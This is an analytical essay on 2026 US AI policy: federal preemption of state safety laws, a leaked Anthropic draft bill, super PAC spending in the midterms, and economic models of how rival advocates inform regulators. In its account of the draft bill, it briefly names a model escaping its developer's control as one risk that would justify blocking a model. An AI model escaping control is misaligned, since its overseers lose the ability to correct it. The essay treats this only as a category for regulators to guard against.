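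Opponents of preemption often quote Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" and try new policies without risk to the rest of the country. Colorado, for example, passed a broad law on AI discrimination, found it hard to put into practice, and delayed it. Other states could learn from Colorado's problems without going through them. A federal law with the same faults would have caused problems nationwide, and Congress might have taken years to correct it.

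Comparing state laws works less well for frontier models. If Colorado has a hiring law and Kansas doesn't, a researcher can compare the two. But a developer normally releases the same model in every state, so a safety rule in California changes what people in Kansas get. That leaves no unaffected state for comparison, and it means Californian legislators make decisions for people who can't vote them out. Supporters of preemption are right that regulating frontier models is a national matter.

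But two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, gave Congress working definitions of a frontier developer and a safety incident, which it could keep or improve. Without them, Congress would have had to start from the companies' voluntary promises. In January 2026, Amodei cited both laws as early templates, according to Quartz.

### Anthropic writes a bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal safety law that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, two of which Amodei had praised in January. It would have left state laws on child safety and civil rights in place.

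Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains how the government could have blocked a model under the draft:

1. An independent evaluator, registered with the Commerce Department, checks the developer's models. The developer may pay the evaluator as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result.
2. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk has to tell Commerce within 72 hours.
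3. Commerce has to persuade a federal court that the risk is foreseeable and imminent, and that it involves over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
4. No other agency or official may suspend the model.

Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the comparison with the FRONTIER Act was the most damaging to Anthropic's draft. FRONTIER sets standards for evaluators, whereas the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin, now at Encode, noticed that the court would have to consider the harm of blocking a model, but not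 the harm of failing to block it. The draft would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought it might leave the public with less protection than existing law.

Commerce could not have tightened the rules by itself, because the draft gave it no power to set standards for evaluators or models. Hashim did think the draft improved on FRONTIER in some ways, such as its stronger provisions on companies' security and on AI that automates AI research. But those provisions don't address the complaint about the power to block a dangerous model, which matters most if prevention fails.

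Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he said the draft translated the company's published policy framework into legislative language for a few offices that had asked. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei said in December that he hadn't read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task. That makes it less likely that the draft expressed his considered view, but it is not very reassuring about how the company handles legislation, because an office that received the text had good reason to treat it as what Anthropic wanted.

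On 30 November, Amodei set out a stricter plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. To slow the use of AI to build better AI, it would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Government would have power over the pace of development and could block training as well as release.

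He also reversed the October draft's approach to the states. He wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points and would allow only very narrow preemption of state rules for frontier models. The plan is still an outline, so nobody can compare it with the leaked draft clause by clause.

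### Who would pay?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who helped shape Trump's AI policy, co-chairs the president's science and technology council. He called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that the many companies that make small custom models cannot absorb them.

He is right about how fixed costs work, but whether start-ups would pay them depends on whom the law covers. Anthropic's October draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes Sacks's warning that this would eventually cover much smaller companies. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million in 2024, as SB 1047's thresholds implied, then 10²⁵ cost about $10 million, which a well-funded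 start-up can spend, and the price keeps falling. His warning is sound for a threshold based on computing alone, but a revenue test like the one in SB 53 would exempt nearly all the companies he is worried about.

Such an exemption can leave dangerous models unregulated, because small companies can build them too. Newsom raised a similar objection to SB 1047's cost test. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

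The waiting period would cost a developer more if it expected more revenue from its new model, so Sacks's argument about fixed costs doesn't apply here. If the rule delayed two models by 75 days, a developer expecting an extra $1 billion a month would lose about $2.5 billion, and a smaller rival expecting $100 million a month would lose about $250 million. Customers would also wait longer for better models.

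A slowdown might still benefit the leading developer. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. If every developer has to wait, their order stays the same. If the rule applies only to the company with the strongest model, its rivals can catch up while it waits. A legislator who wants to know whether the rule was designed to protect Anthropic should look at how the final text treats the companies behind it.

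Anthropic has accepted some burdens that its rivals didn't have to share. Amodei said it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. The delay is hard to explain as an attempt to burden competitors, although he also says that responsible practices help the company recruit.

The leaked draft contains the best evidence of self-interest, which points to a different kind of capture from the one Sacks described. Evaluators without licences, a demanding court test and the removal of state laws would have helped OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic. Hashim thinks Anthropic was protecting itself from an unpredictable administration that had already targeted it. That fear may be reasonable, but the same protection would have applied under any later administration, including one with good grounds for stopping a model.

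Amodei was also involved in legislation before the draft. He says he wrote several possible structures for SB 1047 and telephoned Newsom about the bill, according to 凤凰网. Developers know things that legislators need to know, and SB 1047 probably had no chance while every large AI company opposed it. But a company that helps write its own rules will more easily notice a clause that costs too much than one that protects the public too little. Under the October draft, the public would have borne the effects of any such mistake until Congress corrected it, because neither Commerce nor the states could have done so.

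## What did election spending by the two camps achieve?

While Congress argued over preemption, both camps spent money to influence who would sit in the next one. By election day, 3 November 2026, AI super PACs had spent $79 million on House and Senate races. The winner of the most expensive of those races was a candidate neither camp had spent money to support. There is little evidence so far that the money changed a vote or stopped a bill.

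### The two networks

Leading the Future, the main acceleration-focused network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Its Think Big arm supports Democrats, and its American Mission arm supports Republicans. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* notes that Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders, is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network.

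Two former congressmen, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later to counter Leading the Future. It consists of a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action and three super PACs, one for each party and one that supports both. Public First had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Leading the Future and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

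Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said in July that the group could not use either gift to influence any candidate's election. Its February announcement had not mentioned this condition, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as money for candidates.

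The condition on Anthropic's money probably made little difference to what Public First could spend on elections. By the end of June, the group had about $60 million from other donors and had spent only about $20 million on races, so it could use Anthropic's money for public education and the rest for campaigns. Anthropic's money may even have increased what the group could spend on candidates, because a 501(c)(4) can't make elections its primary activity, and spending more on education lets it spend more on elections too.

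Public First Action doesn't name its donors. In the second quarter of 2026, it gave nearly $10 million to its super PAC for Democrats, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The bipartisan super PAC has to name its donors, who included Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

### The model borrowed from crypto

Both networks learned from Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. In 2024 crypto super PACs spent about $40 million on the Ohio Senate race to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who favoured strict rules for the industry. They also gave smaller sums to likely winners in both parties. Brown lost, Fairshake took the credit, and other legislators had reason to fear being targeted next. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) links this spending to Congress's later law on stablecoins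 (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency). But Donald Trump had also courted the crypto industry, and his party won both chambers in 2024, so the law might have passed anyway.

The strategy depends on politicians' fear, and there were reasons to expect less of that fear in AI. Few voters had firm opinions about stablecoins, but many worry about AI taking jobs or data centres raising their electricity bills. Crypto's critics also had no rival network that could outspend Fairshake in a race. The day before the New York primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that the crypto approach doesn't work for AI.

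It stopped working so well for crypto too. Brown ran again in 2026, and won despite $64 million in crypto spending on the race.

### How much they spent

The $79 million comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. It covers 68 seats and every AI-focused super PAC she follows, as of 3 November (White, 2026, *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published by The Intercept, gives $50.7 million, but only for the two main networks in the primaries. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gives just over $29 million because it covers only groups that favour the AI industry. None of these totals includes advertising by non-profits that doesn't count as election spending.

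Leading the Future raised more than Public First, but its side spent less in the primaries. By late June, groups favouring lighter rules had spent $22 million and groups favouring stricter rules nearly $28 million, according to Transformer's figures in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

White found that $50.2 million of the AI money helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. About $27 million of the total went into one Democratic primary, where all the candidates were Democrats. Without that race, the split would have been close to even, so the totals don't show a strong partisan preference.

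### The New York primary

Alex Bores, co-author of the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target, and it eventually spent about $8 million against him. Bores had worked for the software company Palantir, and said he left over its work on immigration enforcement. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale helped fund the campaign against him.

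Other technology donors then came to his defence. Public First and two other groups spent nearly $19 million supporting him. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million.

With 94% of scanners reporting in the 23 June primary, Micah Lasher had 39% of the vote, Bores 35% and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, 11%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026).

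Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had spent $8 million to help defeat Bores, but Lasher supported the law too. The group told CNBC that it supported the RAISE Act as signed, and it had opposed Bores largely because he wanted the stricter version.

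People on both sides explained the result in ways that suited them. Carson called it "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because Public First had shown how much money it could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed" (Politico, *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*). Dean Ball, a former critic of SB 1047 who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores.

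Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios, for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks. The attacks probably helped him by making him nationally known and attracting much of the $19 million in support, which would have raised almost any candidate's standing. The negative advertisements themselves may not have won him votes.

The result doesn't show that support for AI safety was worth less than opposition to it, either. Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor, gave $10 million to help Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, that put about $18 million against Bores, nearly as much as his outside supporters spent. Lasher was also the favourite, and many of his voters cared about things other than AI.

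Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate. A source who knew the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

### The general election

The networks became more cautious after June. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent.

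The table lists some of the competitive races that AI groups entered, with results and sums from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. Much of this money went into primaries, so it helped candidates get onto the November ballot but not necessarily win. You Can Push Back is Larsen's super PAC, Guardrails Alliance wants stronger AI rules, and Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group.

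| Race | AI group and spending | Candidate it helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, about $4.1 million | Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000; You Can Push Back, $977,000 | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 | Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | Lost |
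| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Don Davis (Democrat) | Won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 | Rhett Marques (Republican) | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Won |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |

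Graham's defeat was the most embarrassing for Leading the Future. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Stan gives a higher estimate of the spending on Graham's behalf, $4.8 million.

A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which AI group had helped them, so Public First claimed too much when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Both Democrats in the table won, and five of the six Republicans lost, including one whom Public First had supported. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Anger about data centres contributed to that in some places, but most of these candidates might have had the same result without any AI money.

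### Why win rates say so little

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's. A group can achieve a high win rate by choosing candidates who were going to win anyway, so these records alone don't show that the spending changed any results.

A fairer measure compares the number of wins with the number to expect if the group had spent nothing:

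effect = actual wins − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

White counted 171 contests in which crypto and AI super PACs spent money: 105 safe bets, 20 likely wins, 44 competitive races and two in which they backed underdogs. Suppose that, without the money, the candidates they backed would have won all the safe bets, 18 of the 20 likely wins, half of the competitive races and neither of the underdog races. The super PACs would then have backed the winner in 145 contests, or 85%, even if their spending had changed no results.

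Fairshake's spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92% for 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones, which is not much better than chance. Even those 10 wins don't prove that its spending made a difference, since nobody knows how many of the candidates would have won anyway.

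Primaries in safe seats are a partial exception. The winner is almost certain to enter Congress, few people vote, and many candidates are unknown, so advertising can matter more. Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans in such primaries, according to Fox News, but Trump had already endorsed two of them. Public First may have a better claim to have influenced the result in North Carolina, where it spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that she led by only about 1,000 votes in the first count. The money could easily have decided a race that close, but many other factors could have too.

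### What influence would look like

The two camps spent money to influence other politicians as well as to win seats. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White told NPR that one junior member would have little effect on AI law, and that a major aim was to send a message to other candidates. Leading the Future wanted legislators who wrote strict rules to expect punishment, while Public First wanted them to expect protection.

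To find out whether the message worked, a researcher would look for members who changed their votes, sponsors who weakened or withdrew their bills, and legislators who decided not to introduce one. Leading the Future chose people who already agreed with it, so the researcher would have to compare how the people it funded voted on preemption with how similar legislators it ignored voted. Bills that nobody introduces leave no record, but the researcher could count safety bills before and after November 2025, when the campaign against Bores began, and see whether legislators who hoped to run for Congress became more cautious than their colleagues.

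The evidence so far suggests that the threat of election spending did little to deter legislators. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose transparency bill the White House opposed, criticised AI money during his campaign and won a seat in the state Senate. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a month after Bores lost. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But the legislators we hear about are the ones who weren't deterred, because anyone who dropped a bill out of fear has little reason to tell a reporter.

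Carson also credits pressure from Public First with persuading OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. OpenAI did start supporting stronger state rules and mandatory federal reviews of frontier models, but there are other possible explanations. The Trump administration was becoming more interested in regulating frontier models at the same time, and the models' abilities were worrying people in both parties.

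### What the advertisements told voters

Most voters who saw the advertisements learned almost nothing about AI from them. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Republican candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". It did not explicitly mention AI, only his support for technology investment to "defeat China", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that AI and crypto groups in the Illinois Democratic primaries instead promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies.

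ArcaMax found that both networks had largely avoided mentioning AI. This makes sense as a way to win elections, because voters care more about many other issues. When David Shor's Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen faster than any other.

There were exceptions. In Kansas, Alliance for a Better Future paid for an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". Voters could at least learn from the advertisement that regulation was disputed, but not what any rule would do.

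The New York race probably informed more people, mainly because journalists covered the fight. Bores told Pluribus News that the result showed AI was at the forefront of politics and not just "a minor or latent issue" (report carried by the Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Voters who followed the coverage could learn that New York had a safety law and that technology investors wanted to defeat one of its authors, but not whether the law was any good.

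Legislators can't learn much from most of these results either. Gober won his nomination, but his voters had heard that he was a Trump conservative who knew how to win a fight, so his victory doesn't show whether Texans want Congress to override state AI laws. The 41 local and state ballot measures on data centres were much more informative, because people voted on a specific question. They rejected the data centres in 40 of the 41.

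## What do rival advocates tell policymakers, and what do they cite?

The rival camps told voters very little about AI in their 2026 advertisements, but they give legislators and regulators far more detail in briefings, testimony, model bills and written comments on proposed rules. Almost all of this information comes from people who want a particular decision, and few legislators have the time or training to check it. Economists have worked out when a decision-maker can learn the truth from such advisers. More recently, researchers have begun to count what advocates cite when they write to the US government about AI.

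### Why a second biased adviser can help

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They considered cases where the parties can hide evidence but can't forge it.

Suppose a bill is equally likely to be good or bad, and there is a 60% chance that a study exists that settles the question. Advocates know about any such study and show it only if it helps them. The legislator is trusting, meaning they draw no conclusions from what an advocate leaves out. They reject a bill unless someone shows that it is good.

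If only an opponent speaks, the legislator always votes no. The opponent either has a study showing that the bill is bad or has nothing useful to say. The legislator is therefore wrong whenever the bill is good, which is half the time.

If a supporter is added, the supporter presents a study whenever the bill is good and a study exists, and the legislator votes yes. The only remaining mistakes are good bills that nobody has studied, so the error rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

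This improvement disappears if the advocates can invent studies and the legislator can't tell them from real ones. Both sides will then present a study every time, so the legislator learns nothing from either, goes back to rejecting everything, and is wrong 50% of the time again.

A more sceptical legislator can do well with only one advocate. Suppose there are 100 bills, half of them good, and the only advocate is an opponent. The opponent has no evidence to show against the 50 good bills or the 20 bad ones that nobody has studied, and so is silent on those 70. A legislator who realises that most of the 70 are good votes for all of them, and is wrong only about the 20 unstudied bad bills.

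| Who speaks | Error rate, trusting legislator | Error rate, sceptical legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent only | 50% | 20% |
| Opponent and supporter | 20% | 20% |
| Both, with false studies that nobody can detect | 50% | 50% |

Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar conclusion in general terms. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the subject and what the advocates want may not need them to compete. Competition generally isn't enough if the decision-maker is naive or badly informed, although advocates with sufficiently opposed interests can make up for some of that ignorance.

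The example slightly overstates how well scepticism works because it starts with even odds. If only a quarter of such bills are good, the opponent's silence raises the chance that a bill is good to about 45%, so even a sceptic rejects every bill and is wrong 25% of the time. Adding a supporter cuts the error rate to 10%.

Sceptical policymakers also need to know what information an advocate has. If people assume an AI developer is hiding bad safety test results when it publishes none, developers with good results will publish them, and those with average results will follow so that nobody mistakes them for the worst. But a developer that publishes nothing may never have run the test, so a congressional aide who can't tell whether it looked for a problem doesn't know how much to read into its silence.

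### Who looks for the evidence?

The example assumes the study exists, but someone has to pay for it. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) considers how to motivate people to look for evidence. A single investigator might be rewarded only if the findings lead the government to act. After finding a strong argument for a bill, that investigator would have little reason to look for one against it, because the two would cancel out and the government would do nothing. Two advocates with opposing causes don't have this problem, because each gains from finding evidence that the other would prefer not to look for.

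The AI camps have roughly divided the research between them. Acceleration-focused groups count state bills and estimate their cost to start-ups, while risk-focused donors pay for tests of dangerous abilities. Neither side would have had much reason to pay for the other's research. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for such a division is weaker when investigators care about their professional reputations or are paid regardless of what they find.

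Later models differ on how much competition helps. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) studied advisers who choose what information to gather, and found that more competition tends to increase how much they reveal. But in a model of political advisers that Dur helped develop, competition makes advisers less willing to produce information, probably because an adviser gains less from paying for a study when a rival may produce one anyway.

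### What has to be true for this to work

Together, these models suggest that rival advocates will inform a policymaker well if:

- for every important fact, at least one advocate wants the policymaker to know it;
- somebody can tell real evidence from false evidence at a reasonable cost;
- both sides can afford to look for evidence and can get a hearing;
- the policymaker has time to read what they send, or knows enough to notice what they leave out.

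Gentzkow and Kamenica attribute the first of these conditions to Milgrom and Roberts, who showed that all the information comes out if there is always someone who wants the truth known. Two opposed camps don't guarantee that there will be. Evidence that AI will be less powerful than people expect would weaken the arguments both for catastrophic-risk rules and for investing in AI companies, so a risk-focused group and a venture capital firm both have a reason to leave it out. Present-harms groups don't have that reason, so a legislator who hears only from the two larger camps may miss evidence that a third could supply.

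The condition about checking claims is easiest to meet for the text of a bill. People on both sides made false claims about SB 1047, but anyone willing to read the right version could correct them. Forecasts are much harder to check, because no study settles whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. In the example, if q is the chance that a decisive study exists, a trusting legislator who hears two honest advocates has an error rate of

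½ × (1 − q)

The rate is 20% when q is 60%, but it rises to 45% when q is 10%, which is hardly better than ignoring both advocates. Competition between the camps should therefore help legislators much more with questions about what a bill says or costs than with the question that divides the camps most.

Cotton (2007) defends political donations with a model in which the groups that give a politician the most money win a chance to present their evidence. A group with strong evidence has more to gain from a meeting, so the politician can infer something about the quality of a group's evidence from the size of its gift, even if the gift is too small to win a meeting. Limiting contributions in the model therefore leaves the politician with less information.

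In AI policy, the size of a gift probably reflects the donor's wealth much more than the quality of its evidence. Leading the Future can give far more than a small civil rights group, but that is not a good reason to think its evidence is better. Gift size may be a better guide when groups have similar amounts of money.

### How a regulator can have too much information

A policymaker can also have more material than anyone could read. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, describes what happens to US agencies that write detailed rules. "Information capture", in her account, is the use of excessive information to gain control over a regulator's decisions. It works like this:

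1. The law requires an agency to consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule, and it doesn't require them to be brief or relevant.
2. Well-funded participants send long technical comments, then follow up with calls, meetings, memos and legal challenges.
3. Groups with less money can't keep reading and replying, so they drop out.
4. Nobody is left to tell the agency which parts of the material are wrong or don't matter, and the remaining participants shape the rule.

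This can happen even if officials are neither corrupt nor sympathetic to industry and companies don't intend it. A participant can win by wearing the others out, without persuading anyone. Wagner took her evidence mainly from rules on pollution and toxic chemicals, but she expected the problem wherever technical questions dominate, as they do in rules for AI models.

In the earlier example, suppose the supporter submits a genuine study, but the legislator's staff receive so many other documents that they find it only half the time. The error rate with both sides speaking would rise from 20% to 35%, even though nobody has lied.

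One of Wagner's remedies is to set the most powerful participants against each other, so that each has a reason to expose the other's padding. She also suggests that courts should defer more to an agency when a balanced range of groups took part in making a rule. Both ideas depend on the weaker side being able to stay involved, which was hard for most of the organisations that took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice.

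### What people cite when they write to regulators about AI

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Washington study, is the most detailed look so far at the evidence US agencies receive about AI. When an agency proposes a rule or asks for information, it opens a public file called a docket, and anyone can submit a comment.

1. The researchers searched the government's official record for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "open model weights". They kept 40 dockets from 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as a report.
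2. They collected 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed extra attachments and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.
3. A language model picked out every citation, whether it was a link, a footnote or an entry in a list of references.
4. The researchers sorted the commenters into six types and the sources into four: research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.
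5. They used statistical models to compare how much each type of commenter cited in comments of the same length. The models allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented more than once.

People marked up about 100 comments by hand to check the language model. The model found 81% to 90% of the citation material they marked, and nearly a fifth of what it returned was wrong. It did about equally well on links and on footnotes, so these errors probably don't explain the differences between commenters. Oddly, a table of results gives 26 dockets for the same 2,664 comments, and the paper doesn't say why.

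The table shows how much each type of commenter cited compared with a business that wrote a comment of the same length. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 2.29 | 3.33 |
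| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 3.41 | 2.84* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.04 | 2.20 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.59* | 1.19* |

The model predicts about four citations in a business comment of typical length, and about nine in a comment from a civil society group or university. Universities stand out for citing research, government bodies for citing both research and government documents, and civil society organisations for citing more of every type of source. Tran and colleagues point out that businesses cite less even though the industry calls for evidence-based policy. Some critics regard those calls as a way of delaying regulation.

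Businesses may be more careful with evidence than these figures suggest. More than half of the 26,540 citations in the study went to websites, and the researchers didn't classify most of those sites any further. A link to a company's technical report on a new model can count as a website, even if the report contains the best available data on that model. An engineer who explains to an agency how a data centre works may also give it useful evidence without citing anybody.

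Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write informally and leave the legal argument to their associations. If so, the figures for businesses alone understate how well documented industry's case is for a regulator who reads both.

Companies may also supply evidence through groups that look independent. *How the insiders win* (Bownds, 2021) quotes research by Bertrand and colleagues on US federal rules in general. They found that a non-profit becomes more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after receiving money from it. Its comments are also closer in content to the company's than those of other non-profits. When a company's grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comments.

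The grants may not have changed what the non-profits thought, because companies may give to groups that already agree with them. Either way, an official who counts a company and a non-profit it funds as two separate opinions will overestimate how much support there is. Some of the "civil society" citations in Tran and colleagues' study could have come from groups that AI companies fund, and others from groups that share a risk-focused donor.

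### Do the comments show information capture?

Tran and colleagues found "little support" for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators by controlling information. Businesses did not send more research, and they cited fewer sources of every kind than civil society organisations did.

That result is useful, but it doesn't quite test Wagner's theory, which is about the total volume of material, including irrelevant material. The study compares comments as if they were all the same length, so it would not show whether businesses wrote longer comments or more of them. Businesses submitted 709 of the 2,664 comments, more than any other group. The study also leaves out meetings and phone calls, which matter a great deal in Wagner's account. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

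The study also cannot show whether the comments changed anything, since many of the dockets never led to a rule. Evidence from other subjects is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite research in which well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had more influence than others on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention comments to protect themselves in court.

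### New research, and people's own research

Preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles. The share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society organisations. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of organisation after adjusting for comment length and the habits of individual organisations. Commenters cited 921 different preprints, 401 of which later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

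Regulators receive a lot of research that nobody has formally checked. This is hard to avoid in AI, because a study of last year's models may be out of date by the time a journal publishes it. Officials or rival advocates then have to check the research themselves, and a small agency may have nobody who can.

Self-citation was common too. Tran and colleagues counted a citation as a self-citation if the commenter's own organisation had produced the source, as when OpenAI cites a paper by someone at OpenAI. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 55.8% cited themselves at least once. A group of 38 commenters made 54.8% of the self-citations, an average of about 55 each. The group included 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

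The researchers had expected businesses to cite themselves more than other organizations did, because an earlier study had found this in the food industry. They found no reliable difference between the types of organization. Among citations to research papers, universities cited themselves 40.3% of the time and businesses 15.6%. Tran and colleagues nevertheless write that businesses "most often refer to their own research", which doesn't fit those figures. Businesses did differ in how often they cited their own preprints, which made up 64.1% of their self-citations, compared with 38.5% for universities. That finding rests on only 117 business self-citations, and the researchers present it as something to investigate further.

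Citing your own work can be reasonable. If a developer is the only organisation that has tested a new model, a regulator needs to see its results. But a regulator who sees the same organisation's work in several comments may mistake repetition for agreement. Because 38 organisations account for more than half of the self-citations, an official could check for this fairly easily.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

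Tran and colleagues interpret their results with two terms from Roger Pielke Jr., who writes about the role of experts in politics. An issue advocate presents evidence that narrows the choice to the policy they favour, while an honest broker presents evidence that leaves a wider range of choices open. On open-source models, for instance, an issue advocate might argue that the government should leave them unregulated, and cite studies that support this. An honest broker might compare the evidence for and against leaving them unregulated, requiring safety tests before publication and restricting the most capable ones.

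The researchers classify businesses as issue advocates because they cite little and rely on their own status and experience. They describe civil society organisations as honest brokers because these groups cite every type of source at two to three times the rate businesses do. Universities and government bodies come closer to being "science arbiters", who answer factual questions within their expertise.

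The label of honest broker is hard to accept for civil society, because a group can cite research, laws, government reports and news articles and still choose only those that support its own proposal. Corporate Europe Observatory, for example, fills its reports on the EU AI Act with sources and uses the reports to campaign for a stricter law. Identifying honest brokers would require reading the comments and recording which options each one considers, which Tran and colleagues acknowledge they didn't do. They also suggest that the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to whole sectors, which seems more plausible.

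For the same reason, the study can't show which AI camp gives regulators better evidence. It sorts commenters by the kind of organisation they work for, so Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz would both be businesses, and the Cato Institute and the Center for AI Safety would presumably both be civil society. It also doesn't measure accuracy. A comment with 50 citations may misrepresent most of them, and some citations may be to papers that the commenter is attacking.

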